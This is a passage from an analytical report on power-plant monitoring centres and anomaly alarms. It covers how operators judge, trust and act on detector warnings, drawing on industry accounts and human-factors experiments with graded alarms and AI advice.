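GE, which makes gas turbines, runs a much larger centre in Atlanta. In Power Magazine's *How Monitoring and Diagnostics Centers Benefit the Power Industry*, two GE managers describe a team of 100 people who watch about 1,000 plants. Alarms enter a shared queue, and a technician takes the next one, whichever plant it comes from. The technician first checks that the data is accurate, because failed sensors are among the most common problems, much more common than failed bearings. If the issue is real but complicated, a specialist in combustion, compressors or another technology takes over. When it is night in Atlanta, the specialist may be in India.

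This arrangement gives specialists a lot of practice. An engineer at a single plant may see a particular failure once in a lifetime, while a GE specialist may see it several times. But a technician who takes whichever alarm comes next will know less about any one plant. Entergy's specialists watched assigned plants and visited several of them once or twice a year, so operators could meet the people they spoke to by phone.

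After an unplanned shutdown, staff at a GE centre aim to advise the plant within 20 minutes, with five to collect data and 15 to analyse it. An operator has about ten minutes to deal with a typical control room alarm. Any fault that could cause harm within minutes therefore has to go straight to the control room, even if the detector is often wrong.

### Warnings that plants doubt or don't act on

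Triage makes a warning more likely to be right, but plant staff may still not believe it. *Mission Critical* (Kellner, 2018), published on GE's own website, gives an example from the centre's side. After the software raised an alert about a plant, GE's engineers phoned the operators, who "remained incredulous" because they could see nothing wrong. The engineers asked them to look at a turbine bearing during maintenance due a few weeks later. The bearing wasn't getting enough oil and was going to fail.

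The operators doubted the warning because their own instruments showed normal readings. Checking the instruments is usually sensible, but this kind of detector is useful because it can detect a fault before the plant's ordinary alarms do. Normal readings in the control room are therefore weak evidence that the warning is false. They would be much stronger evidence against a warning that a bearing was about to seize.

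The plant was lucky that the bearing lasted until the inspection. Erik Verloop of FM Global, a large property insurer, told EPRI Journal about cases in which a monitoring centre had picked something up, but communication broke down or the operator didn't act in time, and the losses ran into tens of millions of dollars. Verloop didn't give details or say how many cases there were, so it isn't clear how often the operators had doubted the warning and how often it hadn't reached the right person.

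TransAlta, a Canadian power company, set up a monitoring programme in the early 2000s and later dismantled it. According to GE Vernova's *TransAlta Avoids Operations Surprises with Advanced Monitoring & Diagnostics and SmartSignal*, nobody was accountable for answering the programme's email alerts, and they led to little action. The programme also produced so many false alarms that staff became sceptical. When TransAlta started again, it decided who would report what to whom before it reinstalled any software. GE Vernova supplies that software and gives no separate results for the new procedures, but its account of the first programme's failure is believable because a vendor has little reason to invent it.

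Resentment can make disbelief worse. Makansi writes that virtually every centre has faced accusations of being "Big Brother", as plant staff objected to outsiders overseeing work that had been theirs. Some also complained that the centres had taken the best operators. Losing those operators could weaken a plant's ability to judge warnings just as it starts to receive more. Entergy invited plant staff to spend a few days working in its centre, and its specialists helped control rooms during every start-up, so operators dealt with the centre when it was helping them as well as when it had found a problem.

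One centre that Makansi describes divided responsibility by time. If a problem could affect the plant within 24 hours, the plant had to deal with it, and the centre handled anything slower. This rule would have settled who had to act in TransAlta's case. It works less well for deciding who should look at an alarm first, since nobody knows how urgent an anomaly is until someone has examined it. The cracked shaft at Waterford needed action the same day, so it would have been the plant's responsibility, but the centre's software flagged it while the readings were still below the plant's alarm limit. A centre with a 24-hour rule would still have to look at every alarm and hand over the urgent ones by phone.

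### Sending alarms into maintenance planning

Some alarms can go to a maintenance planner, without an operator or an urgent phone call. Duke's analysts noticed that a large outdoor motor was running warmer than its load and the weather would explain, and they asked the plant to check an air filter that wasn't due for replacement for months. Dust from a nearby construction site had clogged it. A planner could have scheduled this routine job early without involving the control room.

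Nuclear plants are particularly interested in this route. They inspect and replace many parts on a fixed schedule, and Power Magazine's *Reducing Nuclear Plant Operations and Maintenance Costs Through Online Monitoring* explains that EPRI's researchers want to use monitoring to drop some of that work. For example, a plant would watch a pump's vibration for signs of a worn bearing instead of servicing the pump at set intervals. The alerts go to engineering staff.

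Plants outside the nuclear industry can save labour in the same way. In *Lessons Learned in Fleetwide Asset Monitoring of Gas Turbines and Supporting Equipment*, Johnson writes that specialists who take measurements by hand spend more than 60% of their working time collecting data. A large power company may need nearly 60,000 of these checks a month. Johnson works for a company that sells monitoring equipment, but the basic point is plausible because a monthly visit can easily miss a fault that develops between visits.

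A plant that drops inspections depends on the detector's hit rate, which is hard to measure at nuclear plants because, as an EPRI manager told Power Magazine, they have very few failures. It would be safer to lengthen the intervals between inspections gradually and record what each inspection finds.

A planner also needs enough warning. Vervlimmeren and colleagues plot the prediction errors for three offshore wind turbines before their generators failed. Two of the generators ran clearly hotter than predicted for several months, but the problem in the third became visible only a couple of days before the failure. A planner who reviewed alarms once a month would have had a good chance of preventing the first two failures but almost no chance of preventing the third. An alarm sent to maintenance planning therefore needs a rule that passes it to someone who can respond faster if the score starts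 to climb.

### Discarding scores close to the fleet median

Software can do some of the sorting before anyone sees an alarm. Vervlimmeren and colleagues built a fleet-median filter for offshore wind farms that averages each signal's scores over windows of 1, 5, 10 and 20 days, and discards a score if these averages are close to the fleet's. The long windows detect small, persistent differences, while the short ones detect sudden, large ones.

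Filtering removed up to 65% of the scores. To see what was lost, the researchers looked at 30 cases where a single signal gave some warning of a failure. At least 22 of these warnings were as accurate after filtering as before, and the other eight had been marginal before it. Each of the 13 failures still had at least one signal that predicted it.

With a constant threshold, the filter removed every score that predicted one of the generator failures. The researchers preferred to recalculate the threshold at each moment as the 95th percentile of the distances across the fleet. This threshold adapts to bad weather, but it nearly always keeps the scores of the one or two turbines farthest from the median, even if the whole farm is healthy.

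The study is weaker evidence about false alarms than the 65% figure might suggest. The researchers correctly argue that the filter can't add false alarms, because it only removes scores, but the share of alarms that are correct could still fall if it removed a larger proportion of true alarms than false ones. Their comparison suggests the opposite, since the filter removed more scores from healthy periods than from the 210 days before a failure. However, they didn't turn the scores into alarms and count the false ones per month. Many of the discarded scores may have been isolated ones that a persistence rule would have ignored anyway, in which case the number of alarms would fall by much less than 65%.

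The filter could also perform worse on live data, because the researchers' formula centres each window on the hour being assessed. A 20-day window therefore includes the ten days after that hour, and a working system would have to wait for that data or do without it. The filter also assumes that most turbines are healthy. TransAlta's new programme found a maintenance flaw in one wind turbine's bearings that could have spread through the fleet, at an estimated cost of $40 million. If most of the turbines had already had the flaw, the median would have shifted and the filter might have discarded the evidence.

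At best, this filter would remove 6,500 false alarms from Duke's 10,000 and keep all 70 that mattered. Analysts would have about two-thirds fewer alarms to check, but the share worth acting on would rise only from 0.7% to 2%. If the remaining 3,500 went directly to the control room, operators would still receive mostly alarms that weren't worth acting on.

### Published finds and unpublished misses

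Most of the public evidence about monitoring centres comes from the companies that run them or sell them software, and they publish their successes. AVEVA credits Duke's centre with saving $34 million by finding a single problem in 2016, possibly in the same turbine that Augspurger described. AVEVA's *Ensuring reliability in next-gen power generation with predictive analytics* advertises that Ontario Power Generation avoided "hundreds of failures". Neither figure comes with a count of the failures that the software missed.

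Finds alone can't show how good a centre is. Duke's 400 finds would mean a hit rate of 95% if the analysts missed 21 other problems, and 50% if they missed 400. The finds also depend on someone judging what would have happened without the warning, which is fairly easy for a shaft cracked halfway around but much harder for a slightly warm motor.

Definitions can also change the results. GE (2015) announced that its centre had analysed more than 35,000 alarms a year, helped customers 3,087 times in 2014 and prevented 132 outages. That is one assist for every 11 alarms and one prevented outage for every 265. The same announcement gives the number of assists as more than 8,000, which would be one for every four alarms. GE doesn't explain the difference. TransAlta's new programme had a 52% "actionable case rate", which GE Vernova explains as the share of all alerts that led to a change in maintenance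 or operations. If "alerts" means alerts from the software, the programme is about 70 times as precise as Duke's. More likely it means cases, which would put the programme somewhat below Duke's 70%.

Newer announcements are no more helpful. Southern Nuclear (2025) describes wireless gauge readers that send data straight to its monitoring centre, and Duke's 2026 job notice gives the number of models, but neither reports how many alarms were right. Verloop's stories have the opposite bias, because an insurer is most likely to hear about a warning when it ends in a claim.

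A plant considering a monitoring centre can ask it for the missing numbers. The most useful is how many failures occurred last year on the machines the centre was watching. The plant can then ask how many of those failures the centre had warned about, and what happened to each warning. A failure with no warning may be a fault the detector missed or one an analyst dismissed, and the centre's alarm records should show which. If the centre warned the machine's operators and the machine failed anyway, a better detector wouldn't have helped.

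## Showing operators what they need to judge an alarm

An operator who receives a detector's alarm has to decide whether to believe it. A designer can make this easier by showing how likely the alarm is to be true, the readings behind it, the sensors that contributed most to the detector's score, or a recommended action. Any of these might help operators tell true alarms from false ones, but it might instead make them comply more often with both.

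The table shows how each design might present the alarm for turbine 14, whose gearbox bearing was at 70 °C when the model predicted 58 °C. The other figures are invented.

| Design | What the technician sees |
|---|---|
| Plain alarm | Turbine 14, gearbox bearing: abnormal |
| Graded alarm | Turbine 14, gearbox bearing: red alarm. About half of red alarms have been real faults |
| Raw data | Bearing 70 °C, expected 58 °C, for nine hours. Gearbox oil 3 °C above expected. Same bearing on turbine 13 normal |
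| Explanation | Share of anomaly score: bearing temperature 90%, oil temperature 10% |
| Recommended action | Possible bearing wear. Compare vibration with last month and book an inspection this week |

### Alarms with two thresholds

A likelihood alarm has several levels, which show the operator how likely the alarm is to be true. In the most common design, the detector's existing threshold triggers an amber warning and a second, higher threshold triggers a red alarm, so the number of messages stays the same.

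In the weekly turbine records, 8 of the 58 alarms (14%) were true. Suppose that 10 of the 58 had scores above a second, higher threshold, and that 5 of those were true. If the display showed those 10 as red alarms and the other 48 as amber warnings, 50% of the red alarms would be true, compared with 3 of the amber warnings (6%).

Ten alarms are too few to estimate a percentage precisely. If 5 out of 10 were true, the long-run share of true alarms could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. A plant with few recorded faults therefore has enough data for two levels of likelihood at most, and should probably label them "more likely" and "less likely" until it has more.

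The likelihood that an alarm is real is also separate from its priority, so an amber warning may be about the most dangerous fault on the site. Plants already use red for urgent alarms, so staff could easily take amber to mean "can wait" when the designer meant "may be false".

### How people respond to graded alarms

Psychologists in Berlin tested graded alarms on the simulated chemical plant that Manzey and colleagues used. Sixty volunteers ordered chemicals while an automatic system inspected 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. For half the volunteers, the system raised 68 identical red alarms. The others also received 68 alerts, split into 52 amber warnings and 16 red alarms. Fourteen of the 16 red alarms were true, compared with fewer than a third of the amber warnings.

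Some volunteers in each half had no way to check a container. Of these volunteers, those with identical alarms responded to about 67% of them. Those with graded alerts responded to 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the warnings, or 47% of all alerts, and made fewer wrong decisions.

Most of this improvement probably came from people ignoring more false alerts. The system's settings imply that about 29 of the 68 alerts were true. At the response rates above, both groups would have answered about 19 true alerts, but people with graded alerts would have answered about 13 false ones, compared with 26 for people with identical alarms. Grading therefore helped people tell true alerts from false ones, and they complied less often overall.

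However, grading only shifted the cry-wolf effect to the warnings. People ignored 69% of warnings, and about half of the true alerts were warnings. This did little harm in the game, which penalized a missed fault and a needless repair equally. In the turbine example, a technician who ignored every amber warning would miss 3 of the 8 faults the detector caught, even though a 6% chance of a fault is well above the break-even for a $500 inspection.

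Students in a simplified nuclear simulator also benefited from graded alarms. In *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*, Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012) had 60 students control a water-heating process while answering alarms for two faults, a broken steam line and a ruptured steam generator tube. Plain alarms were true half the time. Among graded alarms, those labelled "Alarm" were true 90% of the time and those labelled "Warning" 10%. For the first fault, students scored 0.47 at recognising true alarms with plain alarms and 0.92 with graded ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That gap was built into the experiment, since nobody can beat chance when all the alarms look the same.

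Their results for diagnosis are more informative. After acknowledging an alarm, students saw indicators that showed whether the fault was real, but the first fault could make the second fault's indicators misleading. Students diagnosed the second fault better with graded alarms (0.76) than with plain ones (0.66), and the grade still helped when the indicators were misleading. But students tended to skip the indicators after a warning. Ragsdale and colleagues think that students who hadn't confirmed whether the first fault was present found the second fault's alarms harder to judge.

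### More levels or a higher threshold

The Berlin researchers later compared four systems on the same simulated plant. Sixty students took part, and none of them could check a container.

| System | Share of alerts that were true | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| One low threshold | 43% | Answer some |
| One high threshold | 69% | Answer all |
| Two thresholds | Red 88%, yellow 29% | Answer nearly all red, some yellow |
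| Three thresholds | Red 88%, amber 50%, yellow 18% | Answer nearly all red and often amber, ignore yellow |

People who used the single high threshold told faulty containers from good ones most accurately and missed the fewest faults, even though that system itself missed more faults than any other. They answered every alarm, while people with the other systems ignored many true ones. Three thresholds gave better results than one low threshold, but two did not improve accuracy significantly.

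Most people with three thresholds treated the system as if it had one high threshold. Ten of the 14 ignored nearly all yellow warnings, and about half treated amber like red.

A plant could raise its alarm threshold, but the researchers doubt that many designers would accept this, because designers could be blamed for faults that the system missed. They suggest that a higher threshold would do less harm in hospitals, where a patient's condition tends to worsen gradually, so the alarm would be delayed but not prevented. The same should be true of a bearing that wears out over months, provided the later alarm still leaves time to order parts.

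In these experiments, 30% of containers were faulty and 88% of red alarms were true. Few plants have faults that often, so few could match the 88%. The detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds watches for one fault a month. If a second threshold for red alarms kept half of its true alarms, it could reach 88% only by giving a false red alarm for no more than one normal reading in 1.4 million, or about one every 16 months. A plant's red alarms may be true only 10% or 20% of the time, and people would probably treat those much as the students treated yellow alarms.

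### Telling people how reliable the detector is

A plant can also tell its staff how often the detector has been right overall. This figure is the same for every alarm, so it doesn't help staff tell one alarm from another, but it could help them settle on a sensible response sooner.

The choice of reliability figure can affect how people use an aid. Schuler reanalysed data from 60 students who had done the drone task with an aid they could check. Before starting, 20 had learned the aid's predictive values, 20 its overall accuracy, and 20 its hit rate and the equivalent rate for threat-free images. In the less reliable of two versions, the aid was right 54% of the time when it raised an alarm and 92% of the time when it was silent. By the second half of the session, students who knew the predictive values relied on its silence without checking 85% of the time, compared with 49% for those who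 knew the overall accuracy and 36% for those who knew the hit rate. The students who knew the predictive values also had the highest total scores.

However, the figures did not significantly affect how often students complied with alarms. They mainly saved students from checking when there was no alarm, which nearly always meant there was no problem.

Schuler then tested with 78 students whether people need such figures. The aid's alarms were correct 67% of the time, and its silence was correct 75% of the time. One group was told nothing about these rates in advance, one saw them as percentages, and one saw them as counts. The information had no significant effect on compliance or total score. In the last quarter of the session, all three groups complied without checking 55% to 57% of the time. The two informed groups had reached that level by the third quarter, when the uninformed group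 was still at 48%.

The counts did affect reliance. By the end, 10 of the 26 students who had seen counts relied on nearly every silence, compared with 5 who had seen percentages and 4 who had seen neither. This was hardly an improvement, because one silence in four was wrong, and these students were no more accurate than the others when the aid was silent.

The figures may help more in a plant than in the experiment, because plant staff don't get feedback every ten seconds from which to work out a detector's reliability. Schuler took the uninformed group from an earlier experiment, so other differences between the groups may have affected the comparison. Posting a detector's record takes little effort once someone is keeping it, but it probably won't change operators' behaviour much.

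### Data for checking an alarm

Manzey and colleagues found that people who can check an alarm seldom ignore it. In the first Berlin experiment with graded alarms, half of the volunteers could open a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. With both graded and ungraded alarms, these volunteers made far fewer wrong decisions than the people who couldn't check. They also completed fewer chemical orders, because checking took time.

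Grading the alarms reduced the number of checks. People with identical alarms checked 92% of them, or about 63 for every 100 containers. People with graded alerts checked 92% of the warnings but only 37% of the red alarms, or about 54 checks per 100 containers. They were just as accurate and completed more orders. So a grade mainly saves time when people can check, and improves their decisions when they can't.

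People judging an alarm in a plant spend most of their time finding the right data. A Duke analyst has about 11 minutes for each of 44 alarms a day. If collecting the readings takes two of those minutes, an alarm message that included them would save the analyst nearly an hour and a half a day.

The message should include readings that would differ between a true alarm and a false one. For turbine 14, a graph of the bearing temperature only repeats the reason for the alarm and would look the same if the sensor had drifted. The oil temperature is more useful, because a bearing that is really 12 °C too hot should also warm the oil. The temperature of the same bearing on turbine 13 helps to rule out the weather as the cause.

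Imperfect checks may be worth less than the laboratory results suggest. In a 2008 experiment by the psychologist Bustamante, people who checked still had at least a 12% chance of being wrong. Checking improved decisions for people with plain alarms but not for people with graded ones, perhaps because the grade had already given them most of the information a check could.

### Naming the sensors behind a score

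An anomaly score combines many signals, so a technician may not know where to start looking. An autoencoder reconstructs each signal separately, so software can calculate how much each one contributed to the score. For turbine 14, suppose that prediction errors on healthy turbines have a standard deviation of 2 °C for the bearing and 1.5 °C for the oil. The bearing's error of 12 °C is then six standard deviations, and the oil's error of 3 °C is two. If the score adds up the squares of these multiples, the bearing contributes 36 and the oil 4, which gives the 90% and 10% in the table.

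This shows the technician where to look but not what is wrong. A worn bearing and a faulty sensor would both put the bearing temperature at the top of the list. An experienced technician might be able to distinguish them by the second entry, since a faulty sensor wouldn't warm the oil. But the list can also include healthy sensors. An autoencoder reconstructs every signal from the same compressed summary, so one wrong reading can distort its predictions for the others.

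People may like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions, so a survey of their opinions can't show whether it works. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, asked students to rate how explainable an AI adviser's advice was after using it in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Students who gave higher ratings also tended to understand the state of the plant better. But they had all used the same adviser, and students who understood the plant well may have found its advice easier to follow. Students who trusted the adviser more also reacted faster, which would be a drawback when the advice was wrong.

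Abbas and colleagues didn't compare people who had an explanation with people who had none. A fair test would make that comparison using both true and false alarms. If people with the explanation answered more of the true alarms and fewer of the false ones, the explanation would be helping them judge. If they answered more of both, it would only be increasing their trust in the detector.

### Recommended actions in a simulated formaldehyde plant

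Software can also go beyond the alarm and recommend what to do. A group of researchers in Italy, Ireland and Austria tested this on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and has 80 possible alarms, some of them irrelevant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe the whole experiment. Its 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few university staff. They had an hour of training, then an hour to handle three faults. The four groups had different support:

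- Group 1 had paper procedures and an alarm list that wasn't sorted by priority.
- Group 2 had paper procedures and a prioritised alarm list.
- Group 3 had a prioritised list and procedures on the screen.
- Group 4 had everything that group 3 had, plus advice from an AI system.

The AI system first looked for readings that contradicted each other. In the first scenario, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed. The controller was on but little nitrogen was flowing into the tank, so the system inferred that the control valve had failed. It then used a physics-based model of the plant to predict the next ten minutes under different actions, and recommended manual control with a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A neural network trained by trial and error narrowed this to 5.6. The system would have discarded any value from the network that fell outside the range.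 The operator saw the suspected fault, its likely consequences and the recommended steps.

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) compared the 23 people in group 3 with the 25 in group 4. The table gives average times in seconds for 21 people from each group. Reaction time is the time to the first corrective step, and response time is the time to the full correction.

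| Fault | Reaction, no AI | Reaction, AI | Response, no AI | Response, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature control | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

Operators who received AI advice reacted significantly faster to the first two faults, but their full correction was significantly faster only for the second. Part of their advantage came from starting earlier, since the advice could appear minutes before the other group had any reason to act. The advice made no significant difference for the third and most complicated fault, when operators had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while other alarms sounded. The supervisor told them to attend only to the reactor alarm, but nobody did. People facing many alarms may find it hard to follow even a clear instruction from a human.

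Faster reactions also didn't clearly lead to better outcomes for the plant. Abbas and colleagues analysed the same comparison and found that consequences such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor were nearly the same in both groups. The group with advice had fewer alarms and set the controls more accurately, but it brought the plant back to a safe state about as often as the group without advice.

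The effect on workload was small. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores on a standard workload questionnaire, though they conclude that the system reduced workload. Of the questionnaire's six parts, only frustration was lower in the group with advice. That group also had a slightly lower heart rate, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

The main worry is situation awareness, which means knowing the plant's current state and what will happen next. Both groups rated their own awareness about equally, but the group with advice scored significantly lower when observers questioned them during the task. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who work through a procedure take longer but understand the situation better. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation, since participants with advice looked more at the suggestions and less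 at the procedures while dealing with a critical alarm. They also opened fewer of the detailed plant displays.

The two groups seem to have answered different questions, though. Amazu and colleagues list questions that observers asked people without advice, such as which alarm they should verify first and why a particular alarm had sounded. The questions listed for people with advice include what the AI system had suggested and whether it was clear. Some of the people with advice got their first question in the second minute, while many others got theirs around the sixth. The lower scores may therefore partly reflect the questions and their timing. A loss of awareness is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

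Many participants didn't follow the advice at all. Amazu and colleagues observed that many preferred the on-screen procedures, and that some turned to the AI system only when they were short of time. Several didn't notice at first that a suggestion had appeared. People who tried to use both the procedures and the advice sometimes thought the two conflicted and stopped using the advice. A plant that adds recommendations should therefore make them match the wording and order of its existing procedures.

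Amazu and colleagues also recommend hiding the advice until the operator asks for it, so that people think for themselves first. They didn't test this, and it would reduce the system's clearest benefit, which was speed. It seems better suited to slow faults like the one in turbine 14, where the technician has a week to act and can look at the readings before seeing a recommendation. An operator with six minutes may not have time to do that.

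None of these results shows whether recommendations help people tell true alarms from false ones, because every scenario involved a real fault. Abbas and colleagues also treated the system's advice as optimal, so participants never had to recognize bad advice. In a plant, the advice will often follow a false alarm, and the cost of acting on it then depends on the action recommended. With the costs used earlier, an inspection pays for itself if at least 1% of alarms are true, and a shutdown if at least 29% are. Recommending an inspection of turbine 14 would therefore make sense after either a red alarm or an amber warning, but recommending a shutdown would make sense only after a red alarm, and only if about half of red alarms really are true.

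## Testing whether operators use the alarm as much as it deserves

A plant can find out how staff treat a detector by comparing what they did after each alarm with what turned out to be wrong with the machine. Control systems already log when an alarm starts, when someone acknowledges it and when it clears, but someone has to add whether the alarm was true.

### What to record for each alarm

The log needs four entries for each alarm:

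- whether the alarm was true
- whether anyone cross-checked it before deciding, and what they looked at
- what they did about it
- how long after the alarm they did it

The plant has to define a true alarm in advance, for example as one where an inspection or a failure confirms a bearing fault within four months. Ideally, the person who applies the definition should not know how the crew responded, because it is tempting to class an ignored alarm as false.

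The time matters because a slow cross-check can do harm. During the first Channel Tunnel fire, the operators' written procedure began with checking that the alarm wasn't false. Foord writes that this check contributed to a significant delay before the train driver heard about the fire, and the official report recommended removing the step.

The engineer then calculates compliance separately for true and false alarms, leaving out any work that the crew had already planned:

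- Compliance with true alarms = true alarms acted on / all true alarms
- Compliance with false alarms = false alarms acted on / all false alarms

If the two rates are about equal, the crew is not telling true alarms from false ones. A wide gap means its checks are working.

Evaluators should also compare these rates with the alarm's positive predictive value and with the minimum value that justifies the response. If 10% of alarms are true and an inspection is justified when at least 1% are, operators should inspect after every alarm, or at least make a check that could rule out the need for an inspection. A crew that inspected after a random 10% of alarms would be using the alarm too little, even though its inspection rate matched the share of true alarms.

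An alarm log measures only compliance. To measure reliance, the plant also has to record the faults that staff found while the detector was silent, and whether they still did their routine inspections.

### A log of 200 alarms

Suppose two crews each receive 100 alarms from the same bearing detector, and 10 of each crew's alarms are true.

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms checked before deciding | 11 | 44 |
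| Alarms ignored without a check | 0 | 56 |
| True alarms inspected | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False alarms inspected | 81 of 90 | 4 of 90 |

Together the crews inspected the turbine after 99 of the 200 alarms, but crew A overused the alarm and crew B neglected it. Crew A sent someone to the turbine after nearly every alarm without checking the data first. When crew B checked the data, it judged well, inspecting the turbine for all four true alarms and only four of the 40 false ones. But it ignored 56 other alarms without checking the data, and six of those were true.

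As earlier, a check costs $20 and rules out nine in ten false alarms, a needless inspection costs $500, and catching a fault early saves $50,000. Checking every alarm first would have gained each crew $493,500. Crew A gained about $459,000 and crew B about $197,000, so crew B's neglect cost almost nine times as much as crew A's overuse. If the response were instead a shutdown that costs $20,000 when it is needless, crew A would have lost $1.1 million, while crew B would still have gained about $119,000.

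Neglect is also easy to miss. If the plant had assumed that the 56 alarms crew B ignored were false, the log would have shown only four true alarms. The crew's compliance with true alarms would have looked perfect, and the detector would have seemed right 4% of the time instead of 10%. The plant can guard against this by inspecting a random sample of ignored alarms. A sample of 20 from crew B's 56 would have had a 94% chance of including at least one of the six true ones.

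Ten true alarms per crew are enough to show that these two crews behave differently, but too few to measure either crew's compliance precisely. Crew B's long-run compliance with true alarms, for example, could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

### Acknowledgements and alarm rates

The control system records acknowledgements automatically, but an acknowledgement doesn't show that the operator dealt with the problem. On a typical alarm panel, according to the IChemE Safety Centre, acknowledging an alarm silences the buzzer and stops the light flashing, but the light stays on until the reading returns to normal. exida's *If an alarm occurs and the operator doesn't ack it* divides a response into three steps, detect, diagnose and respond, and places acknowledgement in the first. Acknowledgement can be weak evidence even of detection. Foord describes overloaded operators who press "acknowledge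 all" because they have no time to read the messages. Anyone measuring response by acknowledgements would count all those alarms as answered promptly.

The standard alarm metrics don't measure whether alarms are true. The IChemE Safety Centre lists the usual ones, including the average number of alarms in ten minutes, the share of time in an alarm flood and the number of alarms that have stayed on for more than a day. It treats a poor score during normal running as a sign that operators won't believe all their alarms. That may well be right, but a good score doesn't show that they believe them. For example, a detector that raised one alarm a day, always false, would easily meet the target for alarm rate.

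Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015), in *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries*, point out that alarm management software can report how long operators took to respond to an alarm, but seldom what made the response difficult. They argue that plants which use only such software may be assuming that operators will respond reliably in a serious upset. They propose instead reviewing each critical alarm against 35 statements drawn from EEMUA's guide, such as whether the alarm looks different from other types. The review takes about 15 minutes per alarm and covers each stage from noticing the alarm to carrying out the response. It can identify a badly designed alarm before an operator misses it, but it can't show whether operators respond to alarms that are well designed.

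### Asking operators about their alarms

Surveying operators about their trust is quicker than using a log, but Schuler's experiment showed that a survey can miss a large change in behaviour. Operators may also base their answers on the last memorable alarm, or say what they think their manager wants to hear. A survey is more useful alongside the log. If operators say they trust the detector but ignore most of its alarms, the cause may be workload, and a more accurate detector might not help much.

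In the Alarm Usefulness Questionnaire, the best-known questionnaire of its kind in the process industries, the operator puts each alarm into one of five categories: action, check, noted, little use or nuisance. The whole system's score is a weighted average of these ratings, and a lower score is better.

Atkinson traced the history of the questionnaire, which first appeared in an appendix to Bransby and Jenkinson's report for HSE, with no account of how it was developed and no attempt to show that it was reliable or valid. Bransby and Jenkinson called the weights "fairly arbitrary". The first edition of EEMUA's guide, in 1999, added a suggested target of less than 2.0 and explained that this came from experience, not theory. The third edition, in 2013, kept the target but omitted that caveat. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition, still includes the questionnaire and an example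 of its weights.

Atkinson tested the reliability of operators' ratings by having them rate identical simulated alarms, and they barely agreed. For one alarm, two of the 13 operators chose "action", three "check", three "noted" and five "little use". Atkinson suggests several reasons for such disagreement. The categories overlap, since anyone who acts on an alarm has also noted it, and operators get no training in how to use them. The alarms themselves may also be ambiguous, in which case the disagreement is a useful warning of how differently people will respond.

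Even with better agreement, the questionnaire wouldn't test whether alarms are true. An operator might rate a false alarm "check" because it needed checking, and a true one "little use" because the fault was already obvious. The questionnaire can help find alarms that annoy or confuse people, but a plant shouldn't use its score to judge whether operators are answering the right alarms.

### Predicting correct responses from control system logs

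The control system could supply some of the entries in an alarm log. For instance, if the operator opened the display for turbine 14 between the alarm and the decision, that is fair evidence that they cross-checked the alarm. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested how much can be learned from such records, using the formaldehyde plant experiment described in the previous section, which had usable data from 87 of its 92 participants.

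The researchers tried to predict whether each person would handle each of the three faults successfully. An error meant, for example, that the plant shut down or the reactor got too hot. The predictors included the type of fault, the type of support, the number of alarms, how quickly the person responded, how many alarms they acknowledged, and how many displays they opened. The best model, a Bayesian network, was right 89.5% of the time. It predicted 78% of the errors, and 84% of the errors it predicted were real.

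A simple rule could have achieved most of that accuracy. Always predicting success would have been right about 72% of the time. Based on the model's success rates for each fault, someone who knew only the type of fault could have reached about 82% by predicting failure for the hardest fault and success for the other two. Everything else in the logs therefore added only seven or eight percentage points.

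The number of alarms was the most informative predictor, followed by the type of fault. Acknowledgements were much less informative, and reaction time didn't help at all. In a simpler statistical model, people who opened more displays made fewer errors, which fits the idea that checking helps. But the researchers counted alarms over the whole episode, and a plant that is already going wrong raises more of them. The model may therefore partly detect failures that have already happened, which would limit its use as a live warning.

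When Amazu and colleagues added questionnaires on workload, awareness, training and experience to the logs, the simpler model was right 84% of the time, down from 86% with the logs alone. People's ratings of their own awareness strongly predicted errors, but those who had just let a reactor overheat may have rated themselves lower because they knew it had gone badly.

A plant could use these methods to find situations where its operators struggle. The methods can't yet show whether operators use an alarm as much as it deserves, because every fault in the experiment was real. A plant also shouldn't use them to compare types of support, because the results for the hardest fault depended on the model. People with paper procedures and a prioritised alarm list had the best odds in the Bayesian network, while the group with AI advice had the best odds in the simpler model.

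### How much risk reduction a plant can claim

Chemical plants in Britain have to show the regulator that they have reduced the risk of a major accident far enough, and they can count an operator's response to an alarm as one of the protections. Suppose a tank would overflow dangerously once in 100 years without the alarm. If the alarm and the operator together fail one time in ten, the overflow happens once in 1,000 years, a risk reduction factor of ten:

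risk reduction factor = 1 / probability of failure when needed

HSE's guidance on control systems gives 0.1 as the typical chance that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. HSE accepts that 0.01 may be achievable at best, if the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps reviewing them. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* doesn't set a figure for the operator, so a plant has to justify its own. Atkinson complains that risk studies often claim 0.1 without real justification.

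An alarm that earns even a factor of ten or less needs more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary one. Above ten, HSE treats the alarm and the operator as part of a safety system. The plant then has to meet the standards for such systems and show, following EEMUA's guide, that:

- the alarm is independent of the process control system, unless that system is itself designed to safety standards
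- the operator has a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and has trained in it
- the alarm has the highest priority, looks different from other alarms and stays in view while it is active
- someone has stated and verified the operator's workload and performance

An anomaly detector would have difficulty meeting the second condition, because "investigate" is not a fixed response. When Bransby and Jenkinson visited plants in the 1990s, they found that written instructions for responding were rare even for ordinary alarms. Only one site, a nuclear power station, had them for every alarm.

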